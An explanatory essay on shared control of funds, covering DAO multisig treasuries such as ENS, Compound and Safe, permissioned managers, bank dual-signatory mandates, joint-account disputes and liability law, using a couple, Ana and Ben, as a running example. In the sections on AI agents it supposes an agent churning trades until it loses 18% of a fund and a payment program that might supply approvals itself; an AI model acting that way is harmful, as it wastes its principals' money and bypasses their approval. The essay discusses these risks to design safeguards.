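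Compound, a lending service governed by a DAO, set up a 5-of-7 treasury committee in 2026. Blockworks' *Compound Token Transparency Filing* (2026) lists signers from Compound's foundation, security companies and risk managers, along with independent community members. The committee controls money for a development programme and releases it as the work reaches agreed milestones.

SafeDAO and GnosisDAO have a joint 2-of-2 treasury, which requires both to sign, like Ana and Ben's mandate. It held about 50 million of Safe's own tokens when SafeDAO appointed an outside manager, karpatkey, in April 2024. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation's *kpk Mandate terminated* records that the funds stayed in the joint treasury throughout karpatkey's engagement. When the engagement ended on 5 February 2026, the two DAOs went back to controlling the treasury directly.

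A list of thresholds could mislead, as a third example shows. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) sells names ending in .eth that people can use in place of long addresses. Its endowment of about 65 million dollars is in a 1-of-1 Safe whose one signer is a program that acts only after other people have approved a transaction. Until August 2026, approval required a vote by holders of the ENS token. Now it requires three of five signers.

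Ana and Ben could use the same technique to fix the main weakness of a 2-of-2 account. Each of their two signers could be a small account with two keys, either of which is enough. Ana keeps one key on her phone and the other in a drawer, and Ben does the same. Both of them still have to approve every payment, but losing one phone doesn't lock up the money. If each key has the 2% chance of loss and 1% chance of a leak used earlier, the risks are:

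- The couple can't pay: 1 − (1 − 0.02²)² = 0.08%
- A thief can pay: (1 − 0.99²)² = 0.04%

The total is 0.12%, compared with 3.97% for a plain 2-of-2 account and 0.15% for 2-of-3, and no outsider needs a key. The drawbacks are that there are two more accounts to set up, fees are slightly higher, and Ana still needs one of Ben's keys if he dies.

Public dates show how long one ENS decision took. Supporters published the first version of the August change on 19 June and put the final version to a vote on 2 August. Token holders had approved it by 11 August. This was a major reorganisation, so it is weak evidence of how long a group takes to pay an invoice.

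### One organisation's signing procedure

*Multisig SOP*, an undated note on a document-sharing site for Ethereum developers, sets out a full procedure for signers but doesn't name the organisation that uses it. The procedure requires someone to check that a new account runs the real Safe program and has no hidden signers, because a compromised website could have set it up differently.

Each signer needs a hardware wallet, a small device that stores keys, bought directly from the manufacturer. The signer creates a separate address for each shared account so they can't sign for the wrong one, and keeps a written backup somewhere else, such as a safe deposit box. The note also recommends a computer that the signer switches on only to check and sign transactions.

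When a request arrives, the signer works through these checks:

1. Confirm that the payment makes sense and that the coordinator announced it on a trusted, encrypted channel.
2. Decode the draft and simulate it, which means running it on a copy of the blockchain to see what it would do.
3. Compute its hashes with an independent program and compare them with those on the hardware wallet.
4. Check the recipient, the sum and the type of operation. The refund fields must be zero, which rules out a hidden payment through the refund, and the nonce shouldn't be far ahead of the account's counter.
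5. If someone has already signed, make sure that they did so willingly. An unusual payment may mean that somebody forced them.

A signer who loses a key or suspects a leak must tell the coordinator immediately. Before the others add the replacement address, the signer must sign a message on the blockchain with the new key and confirm the address on a video call. These checks keep an intruder who has taken over the signer's chat account from simply submitting their own address. The same note warns that video can be faked, so the call isn't conclusive.

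Signers must be ready to review and approve a request within 48 hours, or 24 in an emergency, and must say when they will be away. If an account goes unused for long periods, they rehearse every three months. The group gets automatic alerts about new drafts and completed payments, and alerts about proposed changes to the account's settings have the highest priority. The note sets out these duties but does not record how often signers fulfil them.

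Software could take over some of the checking. The Block's *Safe smart accounts process nearly 130 million transactions in record quarter* (2026) describes Safenet, a checking service that Safe launched in April, as able to stop a harmful payment even after someone has signed it by mistake. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, however, lists this blocking among its plans for the third quarter. During the trial phase, Safenet checks transactions against set rules and records the results. By the end of June, it had checked 455,646 transactions, about 0.35% of the quarter's total.

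### A manager who can take only listed actions

A treasury that invests its money can't hold a vote on every trade. ENS solved this by hiring a manager, karpatkey (now kpk), and letting it take only actions on an approved list. Under the original plan, *Endowment initiation*, the manager has its own Safe. A module called the Zodiac Roles Modifier connects this Safe to the endowment and contains the list. Each entry allows one function of one program and can restrict details such as who receives the money.

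Suppose kpk wants to deposit USDC in a lending fund that is on the list. It sends the proposed deposit from its own Safe to the module, which checks the program, function and details against the list. If they match, the endowment makes the deposit directly, and no token holder has to do anything. If kpk tries to send the USDC to its own address instead, the transaction fails.

Adding a permitted action used to require a vote by token holders. ENS DAO's *[EP 6.41] [Executable] Endowment permissions to KPK* was a proposal to add two more services that pay a return on ETH, two lending funds and additional token exchanges. Routine maintenance also needed a vote. ENS DAO's *[EP 6.38] [Executable] Endowment permissions to karpatkey* (2026), which removed outdated permissions and updated the module, passed with 1.22 million tokens in favour and 0.09 of a token against.

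Such a near-unanimous result doesn't show how many voters read the technical details. For one update, ENS DAO hired the monitoring company ThirdGuard to review the code before the vote. ThirdGuard reported no serious problems, one warning and one minor observation. Most voters could reasonably rely on that review, but doing so meant trusting one expert.

Getting cash out was slow. In early 2026, the DAO's payment account didn't have enough USDC for budgets that voters had already approved. coltron.eth, in *[EP 6.32] [Executable] Transfer $2.5M USDC from Endowment to wallet.ensdao.eth*, proposed another vote to move the money there. coltron.eth, in *[EP 6.39] [Executable] Treasury Flow Automation*, later proposed letting the manager send ETH and USDC without a vote, but only to that account. coltron.eth estimates that idle money had cost the DAO about a million dollars in income since January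 2024.

The second proposal would limit the tokens and the destination in code, but the amount would depend on the manager following a written policy. The text is also inconsistent about that amount, mentioning a reserve of six months' spending, about 8 million dollars, in one place and two years' spending in another, which at the same rate would be about 32 million, or half the endowment. A couple writing rules for their own agent could easily make the same kind of mistake.

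### Who can rewrite the list

In August 2026, ENS token holders gave up direct control of the endowment. The Block's *ENS Foundation takes administrative control of $65 million Endowment following tokenholder vote* (2026) reports the decision, and ENS has confirmed that the change took effect. In the forum thread *Next Era of ENS DAO*, a reviewer who checked the transactions found that they made a new program the owner of the endowment's Safe. This program is a timelock, which holds each transaction for a set period before carrying it out. Only the ENS Foundation's 3-of-5 Safe can submit transactions to it, according to a critic in the same thread, and a security council can cancel them while they wait.

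The manager, kpk, kept its existing permissions. It acts through a module, so its permitted actions don't have to wait in the timelock. But the owner of the endowment's Safe decides which actions are permitted, so that power has passed to the Foundation's signers.

| Action | Before August 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit in a listed fund | The manager alone | The manager alone |
| Add a new fund to the list | A token vote | Three of the Foundation's five signers, then a delay |
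| Pay someone who isn't on the list | A token vote | Three of the Foundation's five signers, then a delay |
| Dismiss the manager | A token vote | Three of the Foundation's five signers, then a delay |
| Replace the Foundation's directors | A token vote | A token vote |

katherine.eth (2026), in *[Draft] [Executable] Next Era of ENS DAO*, argues that token holders are good at setting the service's rules, but that budgets and staff need people who can act day to day. Under the draft, no private party takes ownership of the money, and the DAO keeps a separate account of about $16 million. The Defiant's *ENS Tokenholders Hand Endowment Control to a Staffed Foundation* reports that ENS co-founder Alex Van de Sande voted against the plan because it would remove the DAO from the endowment's chain of control. The plan passed by 1.27 million tokens to 480,690.

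Van de Sande's objection accurately describes the code. Token holders can dismiss directors, but they can't use an on-chain vote to cancel a payment or take back the endowment.

### An AI agent in the manager's place

The Roles Modifier checks the requested action, so it would restrict an AI agent the same way it restricts a company. Documented cases of a DAO using an AI agent in this role are hard to find. A report by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation mentions two products that come close. In May 2026, Bankr and developers around Base built a module that lets an agent manage a treasury within limits the owners have approved, and MultichainZ launched a service for running agents on DAOs' Safe accounts. The report names no treasury that uses either.

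In crypto treasury management, "agent" does not always mean an AI system. In a November 2025 press release, kpk announced lending funds run by a "Rebalancing Agent" and an "Exit Agent", which kpk states are rule-based programs, not AI. Both move money between approved markets, and the Exit Agent does so within seconds of a warning sign. A treasury manager can therefore automate quick decisions without a language model if it can write the rules down in advance.

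An AI manager would be most useful where it can't, for example in reading news about a lending service and deciding whether to withdraw. It could also do a lot of damage without leaving the list. Suppose each exchange of one token for another costs 0.1% of the sum, and a confused agent moves the whole fund back and forth 200 times in a day:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%

Ana and Ben would lose about 2,200 of their 12,000 USDC, even though every trade was allowed and no money went to a stranger's address. A human manager could lose money this way too, but would probably stop after a few trades. An agent therefore needs a daily trading limit as well as a list of allowed trades.

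Firing an agent is also a weaker sanction than firing a company like kpk, which has clients and a reputation to lose. If an agent performs badly, the holders can remove its permissions, but any compensation has to come from whoever operates it.

An agent could start with a narrower job under a human manager. *[DRAFT] Endowment permissions to KPK Update #10* proposes a role for a program that only collects investment rewards and can send them only to the endowment. Both the new role's rules and the manager's rules apply to every action, so the program can't do anything the manager couldn't. To test this, the developers gave a trial role permission to transfer a token that the manager wasn't allowed to transfer, and the transfer failed. With the same two layers, Ana and Ben could jointly set the outer limits, and one of them alone could tighten the agent's rules but not loosen those limits.

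### What 357 wallet users thought

People also need to understand shared control to use it well. *Uncovering Impact of Mental Models towards Adoption of Multi-device Threshold Crypto-Wallets*, a 2023 survey by Mangipudi, Desai and colleagues, covered crypto users in the US, the UK and Canada. Most used wallets that keep the key in one place. More than 80% worried about losing money through a lost or stolen key, yet they knew little about wallets that divide control among several devices.

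The participants then watched two short videos about both types and answered questions on them. Afterwards, 54.7% said they were ready to switch to a multi-device wallet, while slightly under 40% were unwilling. These are stated intentions, and the videos presented multi-device wallets favourably. Mangipudi and colleagues also excluded participants who answered too many questions wrongly or finished too fast. These and other quality checks reduced 524 responses to 357, so wallet users in general may understand these wallets less well than the remaining participants did.

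Participants wanted more control over their keys than current multi-device wallets usually give them. When asked about the wallet company's servers, 60.8% preferred a few with a good reputation, and 34.6% preferred a larger number. Some wanted a lower threshold so that payments would go through sooner. Even after the videos, the protection people thought these wallets offered differed from what they actually offer.

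In an early trial with six people, participants who had watched both videos in a row got some questions wrong, but wanted to change those answers when the researchers asked them to explain their reasoning. Six people are too few to prove much, but couples could still use the finding. Ana, for example, could easily say aloud whom a payment is for, and why, before she signs.

The survey covered the use of several devices or servers to protect one person's money. It didn't cover whether people would accept a partner's veto, and someone who likes the idea of a spare key may dislike needing a partner's approval to spend.

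### Paid signers and couples

Organisations can take precautions that make little sense for a household. Under the ENS plan, each independent director receives 40,000 USDC a year, more than three times Ana and Ben's entire fund. At least three of the five addresses on the Foundation's Safe appear to belong to its directors, so signing is part of their job. The signers in *Multisig SOP* also have a coordinator who follows up with them, and they must never reveal that they are signers. Ana and Ben would struggle to keep that secret, because anyone who knows they share an account could guess that they both sign for it.

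Spare signers make a larger difference. Suppose each signer has a 90% chance of responding within 48 hours, regardless of what the others do:

| Rule | Enough signatures within 48 hours |
|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 81.0% |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.1% |
| 5-of-7 | 97.4% |

If each signer independently has a 90% chance of responding in time, a couple with a 2-of-2 account would miss the deadline for almost one payment in five. Compound's committee would miss it for about one in 40, although it needs more signatures. Two people who live together may respond more reliably than this, because they can ask each other in person. But they may also both be slow to respond when they are on holiday together or have quarrelled.

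Unlike an organisation, which can replace a slow or careless signer and carry on, Ana can't replace Ben without ending the arrangement, so she has to put up with his habits or change the rules for both of them. But she knows what the household buys, so she would notice an unfamiliar landlord faster than a paid signer would notice one unfamiliar supplier among hundreds.

A small club can run its treasury much as an organisation does. Its members can elect five signers, require three signatures, and replace anyone who moves away or stops answering. The treasurer can act as coordinator and send each request to all five at once. But volunteers won't keep a separate computer just to sign four payments a year. They could still practise replacing a key in case one is lost.

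## Dual-signatory mandates at banks

Clubs and companies required two signatures on cheques long before blockchain wallets existed, and banks still ask new customers how many people must sign. A program counts the signatures in a Safe wallet, while a bank relies on its staff and systems. The bank can therefore make mistakes, but it can also examine a death certificate, obey a court order and refund money.

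### One, two or all to sign

Reliance Bank's *Business Account(s) Mandate* (2020), a form from a London bank, has boxes for "One to Sign", "Two to Sign" and "All to Sign", and a space for any other instruction. PTSB's *Mandate Incorporated / Limited Company*, from an Irish bank, offers companies the same choice in the words "all/any 1/any 2". These are thresholds:

| Wording | With two signatories | After a third joins |
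|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1-of-2 | 1-of-3 |
| Any two | 2-of-2 | 2-of-3 |
| All | 2-of-2 | 3-of-3 |

"Any two" and "all" mean the same thing for Ana and Ben today. If they later added Ben's brother as a signatory, "any two" would let the brothers pay without Ana, so she should choose "all". The word "several" can also mislead. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme, which handles complaints about banks, groups it with "any" and "either", because in law it means separately. A couple who choose it thinking it means more than one signature will get a mandate that lets either of them sign alone.

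Mandates can also specify which people must sign. HSBC's *Universal mandate* gives "Two directors together" as an example. A contract clause in Law Insider's *Bank mandate requirements Sample Clauses* also makes the required signatories depend on the payment amount. One person nominated by any shareholder can sign for up to $50,000, but a larger payment needs two people, one nominated by each shareholder.

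A Safe with a plain threshold can't reproduce that clause. If two shareholders each nominate three people to a 2-of-6 account, two nominees of the same shareholder could send $100,000. Each shareholder would need a small account, with both accounts as signers of the main one, like the nested accounts that give Ana and Ben spare keys. The clause also limits only single payments, so one person can get around it by making several.

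A bank can accept a change of signatories without the old signatories' approval. Reliance Bank asks a charity, club or association for minutes confirming the change, signed by two key officials. If a club's treasurer dies, the members can elect another and take the minutes to the bank, whereas a Safe accepts the change only if enough existing keys sign it. But the bank then depends on the paperwork. In one Banking Ombudsman Scheme case, a bank relied on board minutes to withdraw a managing director's authority over two companies' accounts, although there had been no properly executed shareholders' meeting. The scheme found the bank was entitled to take the minutes at face value.

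### From entry to release

In online business banking, one person usually enters a payment and another releases it. OBIE's *P13 • Multi-authorisation for SME* (2018) describes how outside software can take part. OBIE, the Open Banking Implementation Entity, wrote the British standard that lets such software connect to bank accounts. One of its examples is a payroll:

1. The accounts payable manager enters the salaries in an accounting program and agrees to submit them.
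2. A payment company passes the draft to the bank.
3. The bank finds that the mandate requires several directors, and replies that the payment is "awaiting further authorisation". No money has moved.
4. The directors approve or reject the draft in the bank's own online service. The bank can tell the software how many approvals it needs, when each one arrives, and whether someone has rejected the draft or time has run out.
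5. After the last approval, the bank can pay without any further input from the software.

Open Banking's technical specification, the *Payment Initiation API Profile*, includes a flow for payments that require more than one approval. OBIE reports that 665,400 business accounts at Britain's nine largest banks, about 14% of the total, had this requirement, and that these accounts made a much larger share of payments.

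A draft payment at a bank is easier to withdraw than one in a Safe. The software can set a time limit for the approvals, and any approver can cancel the draft if the bank's online service allows it. If Ana and Ben had such an account, and Ana approved a payment on Monday and regretted it on Tuesday, she might be able to cancel it as long as Ben hadn't released it, whereas in a 2-of-2 Safe she would need his signature to cancel it.

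An AI agent could replace the accounting program for any business account. It would read the invoices, prepare the batch, follow the bank's status messages and remind directors who hadn't responded. It couldn't approve payments, because the directors do that at the bank. OBIE considered letting people approve pending payments in third-party software, but left this for the future. Approving payments at the bank is inconvenient for a director who wants to do everything in one app, but it keeps approvals separate from a program that might try to supply them itself.

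OBIE also describes a second arrangement, in which a company's software collects the directors' approvals and then sends the payment to an account that needs only one authorisation. The bank checks only the one-to-sign mandate, so the signing threshold is one even though the approval quorum is higher. A business buying a product in which "the agent drafts and people release" should find out whether the bank or the product enforces the number of approvals. If only the product does, anyone with the one bank login, including the agent, may be able to pay without the directors.

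### What a couple gives up

Personal accounts rarely have dual-signatory mandates. Under NatWest's *Your Current Account Terms*, any holder of a joint account can withdraw all the money, close the account, or tell the bank to accept instructions only from all the holders together. After that, every instruction must be in writing and signed by everyone, and the holders lose their debit cards and their telephone, mobile and online banking. NatWest explains that these services rely on one person's instruction. The *Private client core terms* of Coutts, a British private bank, also rule out payments by card, phone app or website when the holders must give instructions together.

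Most British banks don't seem to let couples require both signatures on a joint account. *Best joint bank accounts 2026* (Cavaglieri, 2026) compares 16 providers for the consumer organisation Which?, using data from November 2025. All of them offer either-to-sign accounts, but only NatWest and Royal Bank of Scotland appear to allow both-to-sign.

In Singapore, UOB calls the two mandates "joint-alternate" and "joint-all". According to UOB's *Account FAQs*, holders of a joint-all account get no debit card or digital banking and must visit a branch together, with identity documents, for each transaction. The joint-all mandate isn't available on three of the bank's accounts, including the UOB One Account, which UOB recommends in *Is a joint account right for you* for its higher bonus interest. A couple who want joint approval may therefore earn less on their savings.

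Too few couples probably ask for multiple online approvals to justify the expense. The technology can't be the main obstacle, since British banks were already collecting such approvals for hundreds of thousands of businesses in 2018. Some organisations have lost the option too. Santander's *Making your day-to-day business banking easier* says the bank no longer lets new customers require more than one signature, because this restricts access and makes an account harder to manage. Customers who opened their accounts before November 2014 can keep the requirement.

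These limits leave an AI agent little to do. Under OBIE's reading of the rules, banks must let outside software start the payments that customers can start themselves online. If Ana and Ben switched a NatWest account to both-to-sign, they would lose online payments, so the agent couldn't start any either. It could draft a letter for them to sign, which is tolerable for six large payments a month but not for 200 small purchases a day. With a 2-of-2 Safe, they could approve the same six payments from their phones.

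They could get part of the benefit by using two bank accounts. Most of the money would stay in a both-to-sign account, and a standing order signed by both of them would move 1,000 a month to an either-to-sign account for the agent to use. Ben could then take 1,000 on his own, plus anything left over from earlier months, but not 6,000 at once. This is much like the budgets two signers can grant in a Safe.

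### When the holders fall out

When one holder of a British joint account with an either-to-sign mandate reports a dispute, the bank either freezes the account or switches it to both-to-sign, Cavaglieri explains. The bank blocks cards and cheque books and suspends telephone and online banking until the holders settle the dispute or agree to close the account. Direct debits and standing orders sometimes stop too. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme likewise warns that a bank may freeze a joint account until the holders resolve their differences.

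Ana's objection therefore has more effect at a bank than it did with the agent in the opening example. Either holder can spend alone or stop the spending, so Ana can block Ben's payment if she acts before it leaves. An agent could copy this practice. When either holder reported a dispute, the agent would stop taking new instructions from one holder alone and pay only the bills that both had approved earlier, without having to decide who was right.

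A freeze can also hurt the person who asked for it. The rent may go unpaid, so Ana may need a new account in her own name to cover it. Ben could report a dispute just to cut off Ana's access, which would be a serious threat if he controlled the rest of the couple's money. NatWest may release a victim of financial abuse from a joint account without the other holder's agreement. This can matter because each holder is liable for the whole overdraft, even if they knew nothing about it.

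Banks handle a holder's death better than wallets do. If Ben died, NatWest would take instructions from Ana, and the account would pass into her name. The bank can do this because, unlike a 2-of-2 Safe, it can examine evidence from outside the account.

A holder's loss of mental capacity causes more trouble. Banks in England and Wales may freeze a joint account unless somebody already has a power of attorney, and Cavaglieri notes that a court can take several months to appoint a deputy. In Scotland, the other holder can automatically keep using the account, but only if it was either-to-sign. UOB warns that a joint-all account can be "stuck in limbo". A both-to-sign bank account has much the same weakness as a 2-of-2 wallet, though a court can eventually authorize someone to sign for the incapacitated holder.

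### Australia's choice between one approval and both

Australian regulators had to choose between the two mandates when they made rules for sharing bank data. The country's Consumer Data Right lets people tell their bank to send account data to an accredited company, such as a budgeting app provider. At first, both holders of a joint account had to opt in before either could share its data.

The Australian Treasury's *'Opt-out' joint account data sharing model* (2021) proposed letting either holder of a joint account share its data by default. The bank would notify the other holder, who could stop the sharing. Companies that wanted the data had complained that requests stalled when the second holder hadn't opted in. The paper noted that most joint accounts already let either holder move money alone. It would have been odd to require more approvals for showing someone the balance than for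 spending it. But the paper relies on complaints about delay and has no figures on how many people abandoned a request.

Accounts on which payments needed several approvals were harder to fit in. Australian Treasury set out three options:

- Copy the payment rule, so that the same holders must approve each request to share data.
- Require each holder to opt in once, after which either can share data alone.
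- Ignore the payment rule and let either holder share data from the start.

The first two came closer to what holders of such accounts would expect, but caused delay. The third was simplest for the companies involved.

The Australian Banking Association (2021) objected that letting one account holder share data alone neglected customers' privacy and control over their data, and put pressure on vulnerable customers. Consumer and privacy groups also opposed the change. PIAC's *Submission to the Consumer Data Right rules amendments (version 3)* records their view that it would undermine protections in the original scheme.

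One holder's approval became the default anyway. According to Consumer Data Right's *Joint account implementation guide* (2025), banks must also let any holder turn sharing off, but they can choose whether to offer a setting in which everyone approves each request. If Ana's bank doesn't offer it, she can either block all sharing or accept Ben's choices. If it does, one holder can switch it on alone. Australian Treasury had proposed that switching back should take everyone's agreement. The same rule suits a spending cap, which any one person could lower but only everyone together could raise.

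Requiring both holders' approval can be dangerous in an abusive relationship. If Ana wanted to send her account data to a debt adviser, Ben would find out when the bank asked for his approval. The Australian rules therefore let a bank proceed without asking for the other holder's approval or notifying them where it considers this necessary to prevent physical or financial harm.

The Australian default is a poor precedent for payments. If Ben lets an agent read the joint account, Ana can stop it from reading more, though she can't erase what it has already read. If he lets it pay his brother 6,000, stopping it the next day is too late to prevent the payment. The Australian Treasury recognised this difference and noted that payments started by outside software might still need approval from several people. A couple could reasonably let either partner connect an agent that only reads and drafts,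 but require both to approve one that can pay.

### Who bears the loss

A bank may mistakenly make a payment that lacks a required signature, whereas a Safe would reject it. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme generally treats a payment outside the mandate as unauthorised and holds the bank responsible for the loss. The bank may owe less if the customer contributed to the breach or failed to limit the damage.

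In one of the scheme's cases, a brother and sister had to act jointly on their elderly mother's account, but a branch paid her lawyer $10,000 on the brother's instruction alone. The bank had broken the mandate, but the mother had lost nothing because the money went towards her own bill. In another case, a man with a gambling problem asked for an account that he could use only with a sister's agreement. The bank made him the owner and his two sisters the signatories, with a two-to-sign rule. He deposited $120,000, later moved it to his own account without his sisters, and spent $25,000. The scheme concluded that the bank had not set up the account properly. Ana and Ben could check for such a fault by requesting a small payment with only one signature and seeing whether the bank refuses.

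English courts have disagreed about whether an account holder has a claim against the bank when the other holder forges their signature. In *Brewer v Westminster Bank* (1952), the judge rejected the innocent holder's claim, reasoning that the bank owed its duty to the two holders jointly and that the forger couldn't complain about payments he had caused himself. On that view, a both-to-sign mandate would give Ana no claim against the bank if the other holder forged her signature.

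Two later judges took the opposite view. *Jackson v White and Midland Bank* (1967) also concerned a forged co-signature, and the judge held that the bank had separately promised each holder not to pay without their signature. *Catlin v Cyprus Finance Corporation (London)* (1983) involved no forgery. The bank had paid on a husband's instructions from an account that also required his wife's signature, and the judge allowed her to sue on her own. All three are High Court decisions, so none overrules another, but the later two make much better sense of a rule meant to protect the holders from each other.

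In the United States, whether a bank can charge an account for a payment that lacks a required signature depends on the type of payment. Most of the law is in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states adopt. For cheques, section 3-403(b) treats an organisation's signature as unauthorised if one of the required signatures is missing. The official comment applies this rule to a married couple who must both sign, and to a signer who forges the other's name. The bank then normally can't charge the cheque to the account, though the customer has to report the missing or forged signature within a year of receiving the statement.

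Banks can take much of this away in their terms. A sample clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Business Accounts Clause in Contracts* says that a business's requirement for more than one signature is "for the business's internal purposes only". If a business accepts such a clause, its bank may act on either signatory's instructions alone, even if the business's cheques have two signature lines. Ana and Ben should read the terms before relying on the form.

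Sections 4A-202 and 4A-203 cover wire transfers and similar electronic orders, mostly by businesses, since a federal law covers many consumer payments. According to LexBlog's *Court rejects transactional analysis as requirement for commercially reasonable security procedure* (2014), a bank can pass the loss from a fraudulent order to the customer if either the sender had legal authority to act for the customer or the bank followed, in good faith, a commercially reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to. Under section 4A-203, the customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the fraud came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor through its own equipment or information.

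Choice Escrow, a company that held clients' money for property sales, lost a case on these rules because it had declined its bank's option to require a second approver. On 17 March 2010, the bank, BancorpSouth, received a fraudulent online request to wire $440,000 from Choice's trust account and sent the money to Cyprus, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank*. Quimbee's *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* lists the four protections the bank offered: passwords, recognition of the customer's device, limits on the amount, and dual control, which required two different users to approve an order.

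In 2014, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled that Choice must bear the whole loss. According to Justia's *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the court found that the bank's procedures were commercially reasonable and that it had accepted the order in good faith. The Arizona Banker (2014), a trade magazine, reports the court's reasoning that Choice knew dual control was a sensible safeguard against internet fraud and chose to risk going without it. LexBlog's title indicates that the court also rejected the argument that a reasonable procedure must include checking each transaction for anything unusual. However, another appeals court had found for the customer two years earlier, in *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank*.

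Dual control means a thief has to get past two users. It can also protect the business if the bank pays after only one user has approved, because the bank can't then defend itself by saying it followed the agreed procedure. But if a thief deceives both users or takes over their accounts, and the bank does everything it promised, the customer will usually bear the loss. Using an AI agent doesn't improve the customer's position. If thieves get in through the computer that runs the agent, they have come through the customer's own equipment, so section 4A-203 is unlikely to help.

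When Ana and Ben pay from a Safe, they have no bank to claim from. They also aren't covered by the British rules that, since October 2024, have required payment companies to refund most consumers tricked by fraudsters into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim.

A refund can make up for a weaker check. Suppose Ben tries to take 6,000 by faking Ana's approval. With a Safe, he needs her unlocked phone, and say he succeeds once in 100 attempts. The average loss per attempt is 6,000 × 1% = 60. A bank clerk may be easier to fool with a forged signature, so say Ben succeeds five times in 100, but Ana has an 80% chance of a full refund:

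6,000 × 5% × 20% = 60

With these invented figures, Ana is no worse off with the bank even if it is five times as easy to fool. If her chance of a refund is only 50%, the average loss at the bank rises to 150.

| Event | Both-to-sign bank account | 2-of-2 Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ben requests 6,000 without Ana | The bank should refuse, and usually bears the loss if it pays | The payment fails |
| Ben fakes Ana's approval | In England, Ana can probably claim from the bank | The payment goes through, and Ana can claim only from Ben or his brother |
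| A fraudster tricks both holders | Depends on the country and the type of payment | The holders bear the loss |
| Ben dies | Ana usually gets access after showing a death certificate | Nobody can pay |
| Ben refuses to pay the rent | A court can order the bank to pay | A court can only put pressure on Ben |

### Control is not ownership

To claim the money back from Ben, Ana has to show that at least some of it was hers. Being a signatory on a bank mandate doesn't prove that. The brother and sister who signed for their mother's account, for example, owned none of the money. Even being a named account holder may not be enough. Cavaglieri gives the example of a son or daughter who runs a joint account for an elderly parent and has never paid into it. When the parent dies, the British tax authorities treat all the money as the parent's. Singapore's deposit insurance, by contrast, splits a joint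 account evenly, according to UOB, but it does so to calculate compensation.

Many American states have adopted Article 12, a new part of the UCC that covers "controllable electronic records", which can include cryptocurrency. A summary published by the Maine Legislature describes control of these records as the functional equivalent of possession. A person can possess something without owning it, and likewise Ana's aunt doesn't come to own any of the couple's USDC by looking after a key.

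Under section 12-105, as given in New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026), a person has control of an asset if they can enjoy substantially all its benefit, have the exclusive power to keep others from that benefit and to transfer control, and can show that they have these powers, for instance with a cryptographic key. A power can be exclusive under the section even if someone shares it. Without this provision, a shared wallet would seem to fail the exclusivity requirement.

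There are two exceptions. Suppose Ana can use her power only if Ben uses his as well. She doesn't have control if

- Ben can use the power without her, or
- Ben is the person who transferred the asset, or an interest in it, to her.

In an ordinary 2-of-2 account, neither holder can act without the other, so the first exception doesn't apply and both can have control. In an either-to-sign account, Ana doesn't need Ben, so sharing the power doesn't stop her from having control. If Ben has two of the three keys in a 2-of-3 account, he can pay alone but Ana can pay only with his help. Ben then has control and Ana doesn't, even though the wallet's screen may list both as owners.

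The second exception could surprise couples. Suppose Ana pays her salary into the 2-of-2 account, which gives Ben a half share. He can't move his half without the signature of Ana, who transferred it to him. On a literal reading of the section, he doesn't control his half, even though he owns it. Section 12-105 presumes that such powers are exclusive, so anyone using the exception against him would have to prove these facts.

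Limits in the account's code don't by themselves prevent someone from having control. The section allows for systems that restrict how someone can use an asset or that transfer it automatically, which should cover a spending cap or a time lock. A person can also have control through somebody else who acknowledges holding the asset for them. A wallet company could give Ana and Ben that acknowledgement, but under the New York State Senate's text, doing so creates no duty to them unless the company agrees otherwise or another law requires it. They would need a contract requiring the company to wait for both of their approvals.

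Control matters most when the money passes to someone else. Under Article 12, a buyer can keep an asset free of anyone else's claim if they obtain control of it, give something of value, act in good faith, and don't know of the claim. If Ben spends 6,000 USDC on a motorbike, an honest dealer can probably keep the money, so Ana would have to claim her share from Ben. Ben's brother gave nothing for the 6,000, so he isn't protected, and Ana may be able to claim her share from him.
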